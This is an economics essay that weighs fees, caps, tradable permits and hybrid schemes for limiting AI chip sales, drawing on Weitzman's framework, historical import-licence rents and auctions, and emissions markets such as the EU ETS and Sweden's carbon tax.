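Weitzman's cap assigns a fixed amount to each producer. Letting producers trade their permits is sure to help only if a chip does the same damage wherever it goes. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed caps may do better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the harms are independent, tradable caps are never the best choice among fees, fixed caps and tradable caps.

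An example with two countries shows why. Each has a cap of 400,000 chips, and their demand surprises are independent and the same size as before. The table shows the expected gain over two fixed caps, in millions of dollars.

| What harm depends on | d | Fee | Tradable caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two countries' combined total | 0.02 | +300 | +250 |
| The two countries' combined total | 0.10 | −500 | +250 |
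| Each country's own total | 0.02 | +300 | +150 |
| Each country's own total | 0.10 | −500 | −250 |

If only the combined total matters, trading is harmless and always beats fixed caps. If each country's own total matters, as it would for a government worried about two separate rivals, trading has half the effect of a fee, whether that effect is good or bad, so either a fee or fixed caps will always be better than trading.

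A permit market also works less well when there are few buyers. To keep the price down, each buyer bids less than its permits are worth, so some permits don't go to the firms that value them most. In Karp's model, this wastes about 6 percent of the gain from trading when there are five equal buyers, and a quarter when there are three.

### Rules that governments revise

Permit holders may also save permits for later or borrow from next year's allotment. *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) finds that this can make a cap better than any fee. Suppose a breakthrough raises the value of a chip by $5,000 and its harm by $2,500, with d = 0.02. The best quantity is then about 436,000 chips a year, but the government has already set this year's cap at 400,000. It announces that next year's cap will be 436,000 plus 36,000 to make up for this year's shortfall. Firms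 expect this, so they borrow 36,000 permits now and buy 436,000 chips in each year.

A government cannot correct a fee in this way, because a higher fee next year does not change what firms pay now. In this example, firms would buy 500,000 chips in the first year, and the fee would do about $145 million worse than the revised cap.

The result depends on the government learning about the danger, responding to it sensibly and being predictable. Pizer and Prest add political "noise" to their model, meaning policy revisions that respond to pressure rather than to real costs or benefits. If firms can save and borrow permits under a cap, bad policy affects the market as soon as firms expect it, whereas under a fee it has no effect until it begins. With surprises as large as those in this example, a fee becomes better again if the noise's standard deviation exceeds about $4,500 per chip. Noise on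 that scale is plausible, since the United States announced caps by country and two different revenue shares in 2025 alone. Borrowing also lets firms exceed this year's cap, which a government worried about an imminent threshold could hardly allow.

### Several governments choosing at once

Compute sold in one country can harm others. Mideksa and Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, find that if surprises are independent across jurisdictions, each jurisdiction does best to apply the original formula to its own slopes. These choices are not always best for the jurisdictions as a group. Suppose five countries share equally in a harm with d = 0.10. Each bears a fifth of it, so each acts as if d were 0.02 and chooses a fee, which it expects to be $150 million better for itself than a cap. But the variation in its sales under the fee costs the other four a total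 of $400 million, so its choice leaves the five countries together $250 million worse off than a cap would.

Mideksa (2020) calls this a "risk externality" and concludes that countries acting alone are likely to adopt fees even where quotas would be better for everyone. The problem may be worse for AI than in the example. A breakthrough would probably raise demand in all five countries in the same year, so their extra sales would add up instead of partly cancelling out.

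### Mixing a cap with a fee

In 1976 Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed that the government issue a fixed number of tradable permits, charge a fee for each unit not covered by a permit, and pay a smaller subsidy for each permit that firms leave unused. The fee sets a ceiling on the permit price and the subsidy sets a floor, so the scheme is a price collar.

Suppose firms will pay either $5,000 more or $5,000 less per chip than expected, with 400,000 permits and d = 0.02. The best fee is then about $21,400 and the best subsidy about $18,600. Firms buy 471,000 chips when demand is high and 329,000 when it is low, which is the best quantity in each case. The mix is $179 million better than the cap alone and $29 million better than the fee alone. With d = 0.10, a mix with a $16,700 subsidy and a $23,300 fee is $83 million better than the cap alone, while a fee alone is $250 million worse.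 If demand can take many values, one fee and one subsidy can only approximate the best quantity.

If danger rises with demand as in the earlier example, the best range with d = 0.02 widens to $16,800 to $23,200, and the mix behaves more like a cap. If danger rises by more than value does, the regulator should respond to a boom by selling fewer chips than planned, which no fee for additional chips can achieve.

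Newell and Pizer acknowledged that hybrids could be better than either pure instrument but did not analyze them because they were rarely used. Several emissions markets have since adopted price limits. In *Smart Cap*, Karp and Traeger (2025) propose a cap that adjusts automatically to the market price of its certificates. For chips, each certificate could cover more units when its price is high. A simpler option is to tie the cap to a published figure such as world chip output, which would stop it shrinking relative to everyone else's purchases. In *Indexed regulation*, Newell and Pizer compared fixed carbon caps with caps tied to GDP and found that neither was clearly better across countries.

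### Is the harm from compute steep or flat?

The formula counts buyers' gains as a benefit. A government trying to deny chips to a rival may give those gains no weight, which removes the $250 million benefit of flexibility. Only the variation in harm remains, so the cap is better by $100 million if d = 0.02 and by $500 million if d = 0.10. If denial is the only goal, a cap is at least as good as a fee unless danger tends to fall when demand rises.

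The slope of harm matters a great deal for other purposes, but there is no accepted estimate of it for compute. The argument for a steep slope is that danger may jump at some threshold. Weitzman's examples include the level of defence that just neutralizes an opponent's offence, and a government may see a rival's ability to train a frontier model similarly. The EU's legal threshold is not evidence of such a jump, and if one exists, better algorithms would keep lowering the amount of compute at which it occurs.

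The argument for a flat slope of marginal harm is that each shipment adds little to a large stock. Another 400,000 H100-equivalents would add only 2 percent to the number sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply that they would add about a fifth to China's stock. The slope is also flatter when buyers have good substitutes. If a company can rent the same chips abroad, each chip sold to it adds little danger, however many are sold.

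Permanence makes harm larger but does not necessarily make marginal harm rise more steeply as chips are added, so irreversibility alone does not justify a cap, though it is often cited as a reason for one. If every chip adds the same small chance of a permanent loss, marginal harm is high but constant, which calls for a high fee. Permanence does weaken the case for rules that governments correct later.

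### Thresholds and catastrophic risk

A danger threshold is a reason to prefer a cap only if the government knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a disaster happens once sales pass some number between 400,000 and 500,000. A cap of 400,000 always prevents it, while the $20,000 fee lets it happen whenever demand is $5,000 higher than expected. If demand is that high half the time, the fee's expected disaster losses exceed its $150 million advantage when a disaster costs more than $300 million.

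Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 10 million chips, and crossing it would cost $200 billion. Each chip then adds $20,000 of expected harm, so marginal harm is flat and the fee is better by $250 million. A cap of 400,000 chips carries a 4 percent chance of crossing the threshold. Under the fee, the chance is 3 or 5 percent depending on demand, and it also averages 4 percent.

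This example shows that an expected-value formula helps little with catastrophic risk. Whether to accept a 4 percent chance of disaster matters much more than which rule is $250 million better. The answer also depends heavily on the cost of the disaster, which nobody can estimate well. If it would cost $400 billion, the expected harm per chip is $40,000, which is as much as any buyer is expected to gain from one, and the best number of sales is zero. Weitzman's formula is reliable only for small surprises around a sensible target, the case for which he derived it.

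Averaging also means that a rise in risk from 4 to 5 percent is exactly offset by a fall from 4 to 3 percent. If a government minds the rise more than it welcomes the fall, it is in effect treating harm as steep and should lean towards a cap.

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang 2026) judges each policy by its worst case rather than its average result. The regulator in this model does not know whether the people who want a good most also do the most harm with it. For a harmful good, the best policy is a ceiling on quantity, though a uniform tax can be best if the regulator knows whether demand and harm are positively or negatively correlated. The model's uncertainty fits compute well, since a reckless developer may or may not outbid a careful one. The weakness of worst-case reasoning is that it gives a far-fetched possibility as much weight as a likely one.

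Even so, it is a better guide than the formula when a mistake could be catastrophic and the government has some idea of how much compute is too much. The protection covers only chips that the cap controls, which excludes smuggled ones.

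## What does the history of import licensing show?

According to the theory, a binding cap creates a rent, free licenses leave that rent with their holders, and an auction recovers it for the government if sellers compete. Economists have measured how far this held in several import licensing schemes between the 1960s and the 1990s. The rents were often large, and governments that auctioned licenses recovered a good part of them. Caps that counted units also led sellers to ship better units, an effect the earlier examples could not show because they treated all chips as identical.

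### The size of the rents in India and Turkey

Krueger argued that firms would compete for import licenses because the licenses were so valuable, and she estimated their value in two countries. In India, a government committee had said that they were worth 100 to 500 percent of their face value. For 1964, Krueger used a more cautious 75 percent of the year's imports, which gave 10.3 billion rupees, or about 5.1 percent of national income. Rents from other controls, mostly on goods such as steel, cement and cars, brought the total to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent. This total leaves out investment licenses, which she had no sound way to value.

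Krueger had better data for Turkey in 1968, with prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira on arrival and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges. Wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed a 50 percent markup for normal wholesaling costs and attributed the remaining 1,404 million, about 2.6 times the cost on arrival, to the licenses. She applied that ratio to all imports, which were 6 percent of national income, and put the rent at about 15 percent of GNP.

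The Turkish estimate depends heavily on the markup. If normal wholesaling costs had justified a 100 percent markup, the same data would imply a rent of about 7.5 percent of GNP. Krueger calls both estimates "somewhat rough", but even half of her Turkish figure would be a very large rent.

Turkey also shows that license holders can keep much of the gain from a cap when the government charges too little. Duties, taxes and landing charges added 896 million lira to the cost of the sampled goods, and license holders still kept more than that. The same could happen with chips. In the competitive example with a cap of 400,000 chips and a price of $30,000, the government would collect $7,500 per chip from a 25 percent revenue share, and license holders would keep $12,500.

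A later estimate for India is far higher. Mohammad and Whalley (1984), in *Rent Seeking in India*, put the cost of rent seeking at 30 to 45 percent of GNP in 1980–81. They included controls on capital, goods and labor markets as well as trade. They also assumed that competition for rents wastes resources equal to the rents' full value, so their figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

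### Japanese cars and the unit of the cap

In April 1981, Japan began to limit its car exports to the United States at the American government's request, an arrangement economists call a voluntary export restraint. According to *Auto Prices and Exchange Rates* (2007), the cap was 1.68 million cars a year at first, 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million from 1985 until the end of the decade. Under such a restraint, the exporting country controls who may ship, so its producers can keep the rent. *Revenue Estimate for Auctioning Existing Import Quotas* (Parker 1987), a memorandum for the US Congressional Budget Office, gives this as the reason foreign governments often agreed to these restraints.

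American buyers paid for the cap on Japanese cars. Feenstra (1988), in *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, estimated that its welfare cost exceeded $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. He also compared the cars with small Japanese trucks, which faced a 25 percent tariff from August 1980 but no cap. Between 1979 and 1985 the quality of the imported cars rose substantially, while the evidence for trucks was ambiguous.

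Relative prices explain the difference. Suppose one car sells for $5,000 and a better one for $10,000. A quota rent of $2,000 per car raises the prices to $7,000 and $12,000, which makes the better car relatively cheaper, at 1.7 times the price of the other instead of twice. A 25 percent tariff raises the prices to $6,250 and $12,500, so the better car still costs twice as much. Sales by model fit this account. Macmillan's *U.S. Imports of Japanese Autos* reports that the models with the lowest gas mileage, such as the Maxima and the Cressida, gained the most between 1979 and 1982.

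In a later paper, Feenstra argued that buyers valued the added features at less than those features had been worth before the cap. He put the resulting deadweight loss at a quarter to a third of the value of the upgrading.

Other industries responded similarly. Boorstein and Feenstra found that the quality of American steel imports rose by 7.4 percent under the 1969–74 restraint, with most of the change in the first year. In textiles, Parker expected the value of capped imports to grow by 15 percent a year, even though new agreements allowed the three biggest exporters almost no growth in quantity. He explained that value can grow much faster than quantity because suppliers move into more expensive products. The U.S. Treasury (1986) found that shipments above quota were not a significant part of textile imports, so cheating was not the main reason for their growth.

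*Price, Quality and Welfare Effects of European VERs on Japanese Autos*, a study of similar restraints in Britain, France and Germany, found upgrading between 1981 and 1983. But it also suggests that the restraint did not strictly bind in France until around 1984, or in Germany until 1985, so some of the upgrading may have been a general trend in the car industry. Feenstra's comparison with trucks helps separate the cap's effect from that trend, though trucks may have had a different trend.

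A cap counted in chips would have the same effect on sellers as a cap counted in cars. Suppose a small chip costs $10,000 and a chip three times as fast costs $30,000, so both provide the same compute per dollar. If permits cost $15,000 per chip, the small chip costs $25,000 in total and the fast one $45,000, or $15,000 for the same amount of compute as a small chip. If all buyers switch from small chips to fast ones, the same number of permits allows three times as much compute. A cap in TPP removes the incentive to switch, because the fast chip needs three times as many permits.

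A fixed fee of $15,000 per chip would distort the choice in the same way, while a revenue share would leave relative prices unchanged, as the truck tariff did. The contrast between cars and trucks is therefore evidence about the difference between rules that apply per item and rules that apply to value, not about whether caps are better than charges.

Counting TPP doesn't remove the problem entirely, because sellers can still improve whatever the unit leaves out. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's TPP but more memory, which helps when running large models. A regulator would have to revise the unit as designers learned to work around it.

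Japanese carmakers also responded by moving production to the United States, since the restraint did not cover cars they built there. Honda opened its Ohio plant in 1982, and others followed.

### Selling licenses in New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand auctioned import licenses from 1981 to 1991 in more than 400 narrow categories, including underwater spear guns and meat offal. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) describes the rules. Any resident could submit a sealed bid. The government accepted bids from the highest down until the licenses ran out, and each winner paid what it had bid. One unit usually allowed NZ$2,000 of imports.

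In the auctions recorded from 1987 to 1990, winning bids averaged about 17.5 percent of the value of the imports. In 1989 alone, the lowest winning bid was zero in one auction and 76 percent in another. The average is slightly too high for the scheme as a whole, because it leaves out auctions in which bidders wanted fewer licenses than the government offered. The 80 auctions recorded for 1987 offered licenses for about NZ$96 million of imports. At that year's average bid of 16.8 percent, they would have raised roughly NZ$16 million.

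The auctions recovered most of the rent. McAfee and his co-authors obtained an Auckland broker's records of 1,447 resales, mainly of clothing licenses. On average, licenses resold for 33 percent of the value of the imports, after an adjustment for interest, while winning bids in the same auctions averaged 26 percent. The government therefore received about four fifths of the licenses' average resale price.

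It is hard to explain why bidders paid so much less than the licenses were worth. They may have bid cautiously for fear of paying too much. But in a simple model in the paper, this fear produces a gap of more than 20 percent only if there are three bidders or fewer, and these auctions usually attracted dozens. Large buyers may also have bid low on some units to reduce their total bill, though the data gave little support for this. McAfee and colleagues tentatively conclude that brokers bought licenses to speculate and charged high prices when demand turned out to be strong. They admit that this is puzzling, since anyone who disliked the brokers' prices could have entered the next auction.

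In most categories, licenses seem to have been spread among more than one or two firms. The average auction had 24 winning bids in 1987 and 60 in 1990, and bidders typically made about two bids each, which suggests ten to thirty winners in a typical auction. However, some auctions had only one winning bid, and these counts do not measure how much each winner bought. The rules also discouraged concentration. The New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licence Tender Notices* (1981) limited how many units a bidder could bid for in the first round. In a later round for Australian goods, bidders also had to sign a statement that they were not acting for anyone else, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *ANZCERTA Tender Results*.

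Many winning bidders in New Zealand defaulted until 1986, when the government began requiring security deposits, which ended the defaults. By 1991, the New Zealand Gazette's *Import Licensing Determinations* required a non-refundable deposit of 25 percent with every bid. Australia also required deposits when it auctioned import licenses in the 1980s, to prevent frivolous bids. But Imai, Krishna and Mukhopadhyay (2004), in *Do security deposit rates matter*, used a middleman's records to show that the Australian deposits may have caused losses in the resale market.

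Both governments planned to replace their quotas with equivalent tariffs, and wanted to use the bids to calculate them. New Zealand never did this, but it usually started by abolishing the quotas that attracted low bids. This gave domestic manufacturers a reason to bid high for licenses they did not need, because high bids could keep imports restricted for longer. A government that used permit prices to decide next year's chip cap would give companies a similar reason to manipulate their bids.

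New Zealand also expanded its licenses after 1984, which lowered the prices bidders would pay. Pickford (1987), in *Industry Inefficiency, Monopoly and Import Liberalization in New Zealand*, estimated that this liberalization would raise national welfare by 0.28 percent of GDP. This gain is small compared with the rents in India and Turkey, but it excludes money that moves from license holders back to buyers.

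### Resale prices in Hong Kong

Under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, rich countries capped textile and clothing imports from developing ones, country by country. Hong Kong gave its export licenses to firms for free, in proportion to their past shipments. If one company made the clothes and another exported them, each received half. Firms could then sell a license permanently or only for the rest of the year.

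These sales made Hong Kong the main source of data on textile rents. *License Price Paths* (Krishna and Tan, 1992) cites an estimate that American clothing quotas created $218 million of rent there in 1980, or 23 percent of the value of the clothing. By another estimate, a tariff would have had to be 9 percent in 1981 and 37 percent in 1982 to match the textile quotas. A charge set to match the 1981 quotas would therefore have been only about a quarter of what was needed a year later.

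Such estimates treat the license price as if it were the rent. Krishna and Tan explain why the two can differ. A license lasts a year, so its holder can wait for a better moment to use it. Suppose it is worth $100 when American demand is strong and nothing when demand is weak, that each is equally likely in any period, and that the license lasts three periods. A holder who had to choose the period in advance would value it at $50. A holder who can wait gets nothing only if demand is weak in all three periods, so the license is worth $87.50 at the start. If it is still unused, it is worth $75 with two periods left and $50 with one. If holders compete, however, they use more licenses when demand is strong, which can eliminate the extra value of waiting. The license price should then rise at the rate of interest.

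A license could also entitle its holder to another one the next year. If a firm used less than 95 percent of its quota, its quota for the following year was cut to the amount it had used. A firm that sold its license for one year kept the right to renew it, so in a bad year it might pay another firm to use the license. A permanent transfer included the renewal right, so its price could not be negative.

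The trade press accused Hong Kong's license holders of rigging prices. Krishna and Tan tested this with monthly data on prices and license use. They found that where fewer firms held the licenses, the timing of supply changed as models of market power predict. Holders had little reason to withhold licenses for the whole year, because they would have lost them under the use-it-or-lose-it rule. The rule therefore limited their market power over the total quantity supplied, but not over when in the year they supplied it.

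License prices also did not include the part of the rent that never reached Hong Kong. *Rent Sharing in the Multi-fibre Arrangement* (1994) compared American clothing prices with Hong Kong prices plus the cost of the license, tariffs and transport. The two would have been equal if sellers and license holders had faced full competition and kept the whole rent. American prices were higher, which suggests that American importers kept a substantial part of it.

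### The American debate about auctions

Much of the rent from American import quotas went abroad, and in the 1980s several economists and officials wanted the government to auction the import rights instead. The US International Trade Commission recommended this for footwear in 1985. In *Auction quotas and United States trade policy* (Institute for International Economics, 1987), C. Fred Bergsten and three co-authors estimated that auctions could raise $5.15 billion a year.

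Parker put the figure at $3.7 billion for 1987. Clothing accounted for $2.2 billion, which he calculated by applying a rent of 20 percent to $10.9 billion of imports. He took the 20 percent mainly from Hong Kong license prices in 1980, although Hong Kong was the most efficient supplier and faced the tightest caps. For sugar, he multiplied a gap of up to 15 cents a pound between American and world prices by 2 billion pounds of imports to get $0.3 billion. The peanut quota was so close to a complete ban that all the licenses together were worth about $220,000.

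Parker's totals assume perfect competition and that foreign governments would keep limiting their exports after losing the rent. He doubted the second assumption. An exporting country that had accepted a restraint to protect its producers' profits might abandon it, and without a limit there would be no rent to collect. The United States could have imposed its own quotas instead, but other countries might have retaliated. Bergsten and his co-authors also expected trade disputes and demands for compensation. The United States did not adopt quota auctions as a general policy.

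### What carries over to chips

Capping the number of chips should also encourage higher quality, because this effect doesn't depend on competition. Even a dominant seller wants to earn as much as possible from each chip it may ship. The effect could be much larger than in steel, where quality rose 7.4 percent over the whole restraint, because performance per AI chip has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year even without a cap.

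New Zealand recovered four fifths of the licenses' resale value, but an auction of licenses to buy AI chips probably would not. New Zealand's bidders could buy shirts and jackets from many foreign suppliers, none of which could raise its price enough to make the licenses worthless. A dominant chip seller could, and Krishna found that even with a few foreign sellers, the government may earn nothing unless the cap is tight. The New Zealand result is more relevant to an auction among cloud companies for the right to use chips they already own, since the chip seller would have less control over the outcome. But a handful of large bidders could hold prices down more easily than dozens of clothing importers could.

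Large buyers can also capture some of the rent without owning licenses, as American clothing importers seem to have done. If the United States gave a chipmaker free export licenses, a big Chinese buyer might capture some of their value by bargaining for a lower price. Nvidia's market power makes this less likely for its best chips than it was for Hong Kong shirts.

Japan's government had to agree to limit car exports, and the rent helped make the limit acceptable to its carmakers. The American government can cap its own companies' chip exports without their consent, so it can take the rent without the cap collapsing, although the seller will lobby against losing it. The country that receives the chips can still retaliate, for instance by telling its companies not to buy them.

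A security aim also changes which license rules make sense. Hong Kong's 95 percent rule and a similar New Zealand penalty for leaving a quarter of a license unused pushed firms to use their licenses in full. A government trying to deny compute to a rival would welcome unused permits. But it might still want such a rule for permits at home, where a large company could otherwise buy them to keep chips away from competitors. Free resale is also a problem because a security agency cares very much who ends up with a chip, whereas trade officials did not much care which shop imported a jacket.

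Allocation by past shipments is less suitable for compute than it was for textiles because chips become obsolete quickly. A company that bought many chips three years ago may no longer be an important developer, and a new company would start with no permits. Fast obsolescence also makes it more important how long a permit lasts. New Zealand removed the expiry date from its licenses in 1988, which did little harm when the licenses were for a fixed value of clothing. If a permit for one chip never expired, a company could save it for two years and, at the recent rate of improvement, buy a chip with about two and a half times as much compute.

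## What do emissions permits and carbon taxes show?

Import quotas are good evidence of who collects the rent from a cap. Some emissions markets have run for decades, so we can learn more from them about what happens when a government forecasts demand badly or keeps changing its rules. In these markets, power stations and factories must hand in one tradable permit for each ton of pollution they emit. A carbon tax instead charges them for each ton.

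### Europe's first cap

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005. According to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, it covers about 40 percent of the EU's emissions, including those from power stations, heavy industry and flights within Europe. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, national governments decided how many permits to issue and gave almost all of them away. The European Commission acknowledges that governments had no reliable emissions data, so they based their caps on estimates.

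Most of the estimates were too high. In late April 2006, several countries published their first verified emissions figures, which were well below what traders had expected. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) reports that the permit price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May. It reached zero in 2007. Over the whole phase, only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the UK emitted more than their allocations, according to the NAO's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2012).

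A small surplus caused this. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were only about 3 percent below the number of permits. But companies could not carry unused permits into the second phase, so a permit about to expire had value only if some company might run short.

The cap may have reduced emissions even though the permit price crashed. A factory with spare permits may have received too many, or it may have cut its emissions because permits cost €30. Ellerman and Buchner point out that comparing the number of permits with emissions cannot show which happened.

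Small forecasting errors matter most when a cap is close to what companies would have done anyway. In the competitive chip market from the earlier sections, buyers take 800,000 chips without a rule. A cap of 780,000 makes a permit worth $1,000, but if demand turns out 3 percent lower than expected, the permit is worth nothing. Under a cap of 400,000, demand would have to fall by half before a permit became worthless.

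### Free permits and windfall profits

Electricity became more expensive even when power companies received their permits for free. A company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have earned by selling it. If a permit for one tonne of carbon dioxide sells for €30, this adds about €30 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a coal plant, which emits roughly a tonne to generate it. Ifri's *Which lessons have we learned* reports that electricity prices rose as operators counted up to €30 a tonne in their costs. Customers paid much as they would have if the companies had bought the permits, and the companies kept the money they would have spent on them.

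The same reasoning applies to a government that gives cloud companies free chip permits. If the companies could sell those permits, they would have little reason to charge less for computing time than if they had bought the permits.

Since 2013, most European power companies have had to buy their permits, while industries that compete with foreign producers still receive many for free. *The EU's Emissions Trading System* (2020), a report by the EU's auditors, found that free permits still made up more than 40 percent of the total and that governments had done little to target them.

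ESMA's *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), by the EU's financial markets regulator, reports that 589 million permits were auctioned in 2025 for €43 billion and 492 million were given away. At that year's average price of €74, the free permits were worth about €36 billion. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) puts auction revenue since 2013 at more than €270 billion and the value of free permits at about €255 billion.

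### Saving permits, and the reserve

Companies have been able to carry permits forward since the second phase began in 2008. Soon afterwards the financial crisis cut industrial output, and companies accumulated a large surplus. In *Prices versus quantities*, Hsu notes that EU emissions fell by 7.2 percent in the crisis and argues that a cap wastes the opportunity to reduce them further. Once a recession has brought emissions below the cap, companies have no reason to make more cuts, whereas a tax would still reward them for doing so.

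Hsu's argument is too strong for a market in which companies can save permits. A spare permit may be valuable later, so companies still have some reason to cut emissions now. European prices stayed low for years but did not return to zero. *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO2 Emissions Despite Low Prices* (Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin, 2020) estimates that the market prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU total.

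The EU eventually dealt with the surplus through the market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019. When companies together hold more than 833 million unused permits, the EU auctions fewer new ones and puts the difference in the reserve, and it releases some when companies hold too few. According to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*, the surplus for 2025 was 1,023 million. Under the current rules, the EU withholds about 190 million permits from auction in response, almost a third of the number sold in 2025.

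The EU also cancels permits when the reserve grows too large. According to a Commission statement republished by Emirates7, it had canceled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, which is almost three years of covered emissions at the current rate. The permit price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. Traders had good reason to expect scarcer permits, though the cap was also tightening and gas prices rose sharply in 2021.

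### When another policy cuts demand

Cancellation also matters because of what economists call the waterbed effect. If a country closes its coal plants, its power companies need fewer permits, and polluters elsewhere can buy the spare ones. Total emissions stay at the cap and only the permit price falls.

The chip market would work the same way. Suppose a cap of 400,000 chips makes permits worth $20,000 each, and a separate limit on data centers' electricity use then removes demand for 100,000 chips. The permit price would fall to $15,000 and other buyers would take those chips, so sales would remain at 400,000. With a $20,000 fee instead of a cap, sales would fall to 300,000.

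The European reserve weakens this effect. Closing a coal plant adds to the surplus of permits, so the EU auctions fewer later and may cancel some of those it withholds. But S&P Global reports that in April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop canceling permits when the reserve exceeds 400 million. Those permits could then return to the market, and the emissions saved by closing the plant could occur later.

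### Prices and politics in 2025 and 2026

Emissions from the sectors covered by the European emissions market have halved since 2005, though subsidies for renewable energy and weak industrial output account for part of the fall. Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*, reports that emissions from these sectors fell by 2 percent in 2025, to about 1.16 billion tonnes.

The permit price has been much less steady. It reached €90 in January 2026 and fell to €64 in March. ING (2026) attributes much of the early drop to fear that the EU would loosen its rules, and ESMA also mentions the effect of Middle East conflicts on energy prices. By August the price had risen to between €82 and €85, according to RiEnergia.

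Price swings this large make investment harder to plan. A new furnace that avoids 100,000 tonnes of emissions a year would save its owner €9 million annually at the January price and €6.4 million at the March price. A fixed tax would have made the saving predictable, at least until the government changed the rate.

Argus Media's *Carbon* (2026) describes "intense lobbying" over the rules. In March, ten countries including Italy and Poland told the Commission that the system was an "existential risk" to some industries. Spain, the Netherlands and five others asked the Commission not to gut the system. In July the Commission proposed to extend free permits for some industries from 2034 to 2038, on condition that companies invest the permits' full value in cutting emissions in the EU. It also proposed to lower the cap more slowly, by 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and 1.7 percent from 2036, compared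 with 4.4 percent under the rules for 2028 onwards.

The environmental group WWF estimates that these changes would allow 2 billion more tonnes of emissions, nearly two years' worth at the current rate. The Commission maintains that they are compatible with the EU's 2040 climate target. Some lobbying has since won further concessions. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports a provisional deal in November for about 121 million free permits, worth roughly €10 billion at August prices. A few days later, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described a leaked compromise with more concessions to industry.

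So auctioning has not ended the competition for free permits that Krueger described. As long as the government gives away permits worth tens of billions of euros, companies have reason to lobby for a larger share. If buying frontier chips required a permit, a few AI companies would have just as much at stake, and they could organize more easily than the owners of thousands of factories.

### How new rules made American sulphur permits worthless

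In 1995, the United States began a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Its cap eventually limited power plants to about half of their 1980 emissions. In *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform limit on emission rates. But they found that companies had realized little of that saving in the first two years. Cheaper low-sulphur coal and better technology had also lowered the cost of cutting emissions, they found, so trading could save less than many people had expected.

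In 2004, the government began to develop the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would require companies to hand in at least two permits for each ton they emitted if the permits were issued in 2010 or later. Older permits would still cover a full ton, so it made sense to save them. The price, which had been below $200 a ton for most of the program's life, rose to about $1,600 by the end of 2005.

The price began to fall in 2006 as the government reconsidered the rule. In 2008 a federal court ruled against it, partly because trading across the whole region did not guarantee that each state would stop polluting its neighbors. The government's replacement rule used new permits and restricted trading between states, so the old permits lost almost all their value. Pizer and Prest use this case to illustrate their point that expected policy, good or bad, moves the price of saved permits long before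 the policy takes effect.

Companies that had cut emissions early to save permits lost that investment. A chip regulator that later wanted to replace its permits would face the same problem. Canceling saved permits would make companies less willing to save the next kind, while honoring them would let companies use old permits to get around a tighter cap.

### Price floors and ceilings in use

California and the northeastern states have limited how far their permit prices can move. California's auctions began in 2012 with a minimum price of $10 a ton, which rises every year by 5 percent plus inflation. The state enforces the minimum by refusing to sell below it. In May 2016, companies bought only about a tenth of the permits on offer, and the state withheld the rest until demand recovered. Since 2021, California has also had a firm price ceiling, initially $65, at which the state will sell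 companies as many more permits as they need.

The northeastern market, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, covers power plants. Hsu notes that its auction price fell by 30 percent between June and September 2009. From 2010 to 2012, the price stayed at the floor of just under $2 a ton. The floor kept the price from reaching zero, but a price that low gave companies little reason to change anything. The states then cut the cap by almost half.

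They also created a reserve of extra permits, which they sell when the price reaches a trigger. In September 2015, when the trigger was $6, companies bought all 10 million permits in the reserve. The auction price settled at $6.02, and three months later it was $7.50. A limited reserve slows a price rise but cannot stop it once its permits are sold. The EU has chosen a similar design for a second market, covering road transport and buildings, which is due to start in 2028. According to Dwyer, the EU will release 40 million more permits if the price exceeds €45.

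For chips, the choice between a firm price ceiling and a limited reserve depends on why the government wants a cap. With a firm ceiling, companies know the highest price they will pay, but they can buy any number of chips at that price. A government that fears crossing a particular danger threshold would need a limited reserve, and would have to accept that the price might rise well above the trigger.

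### Sweden's carbon tax

Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991 at about $30 a tonne and later raised it to more than $100. Julius Andersson's 2019 paper, *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, estimated the tax's effect on transport emissions. It compared Sweden with a weighted average of other rich countries whose transport emissions had closely followed Sweden's before 1990. Between 1990 and 2005, Sweden's transport emissions were on average about 11 percent below that weighted average.

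The carbon tax caused only part of that, because Sweden also began to charge value-added tax on fuel at about the same time. Andersson attributes a reduction of about 6 percent to the carbon tax alone. He also finds that drivers cut fuel use about three times as much in response to the carbon tax as to an equal rise in the market price, perhaps because they expected the tax to last.

This is a modest effect for a high tax, and it illustrates the main weakness of using a charge to reach a particular quantity. People had few substitutes for driving, so they mostly paid. AI companies may do the same if they think falling behind a competitor would cost them more than the fee. Nobody has measured how strongly they would respond to a fee.

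### Did production move abroad?

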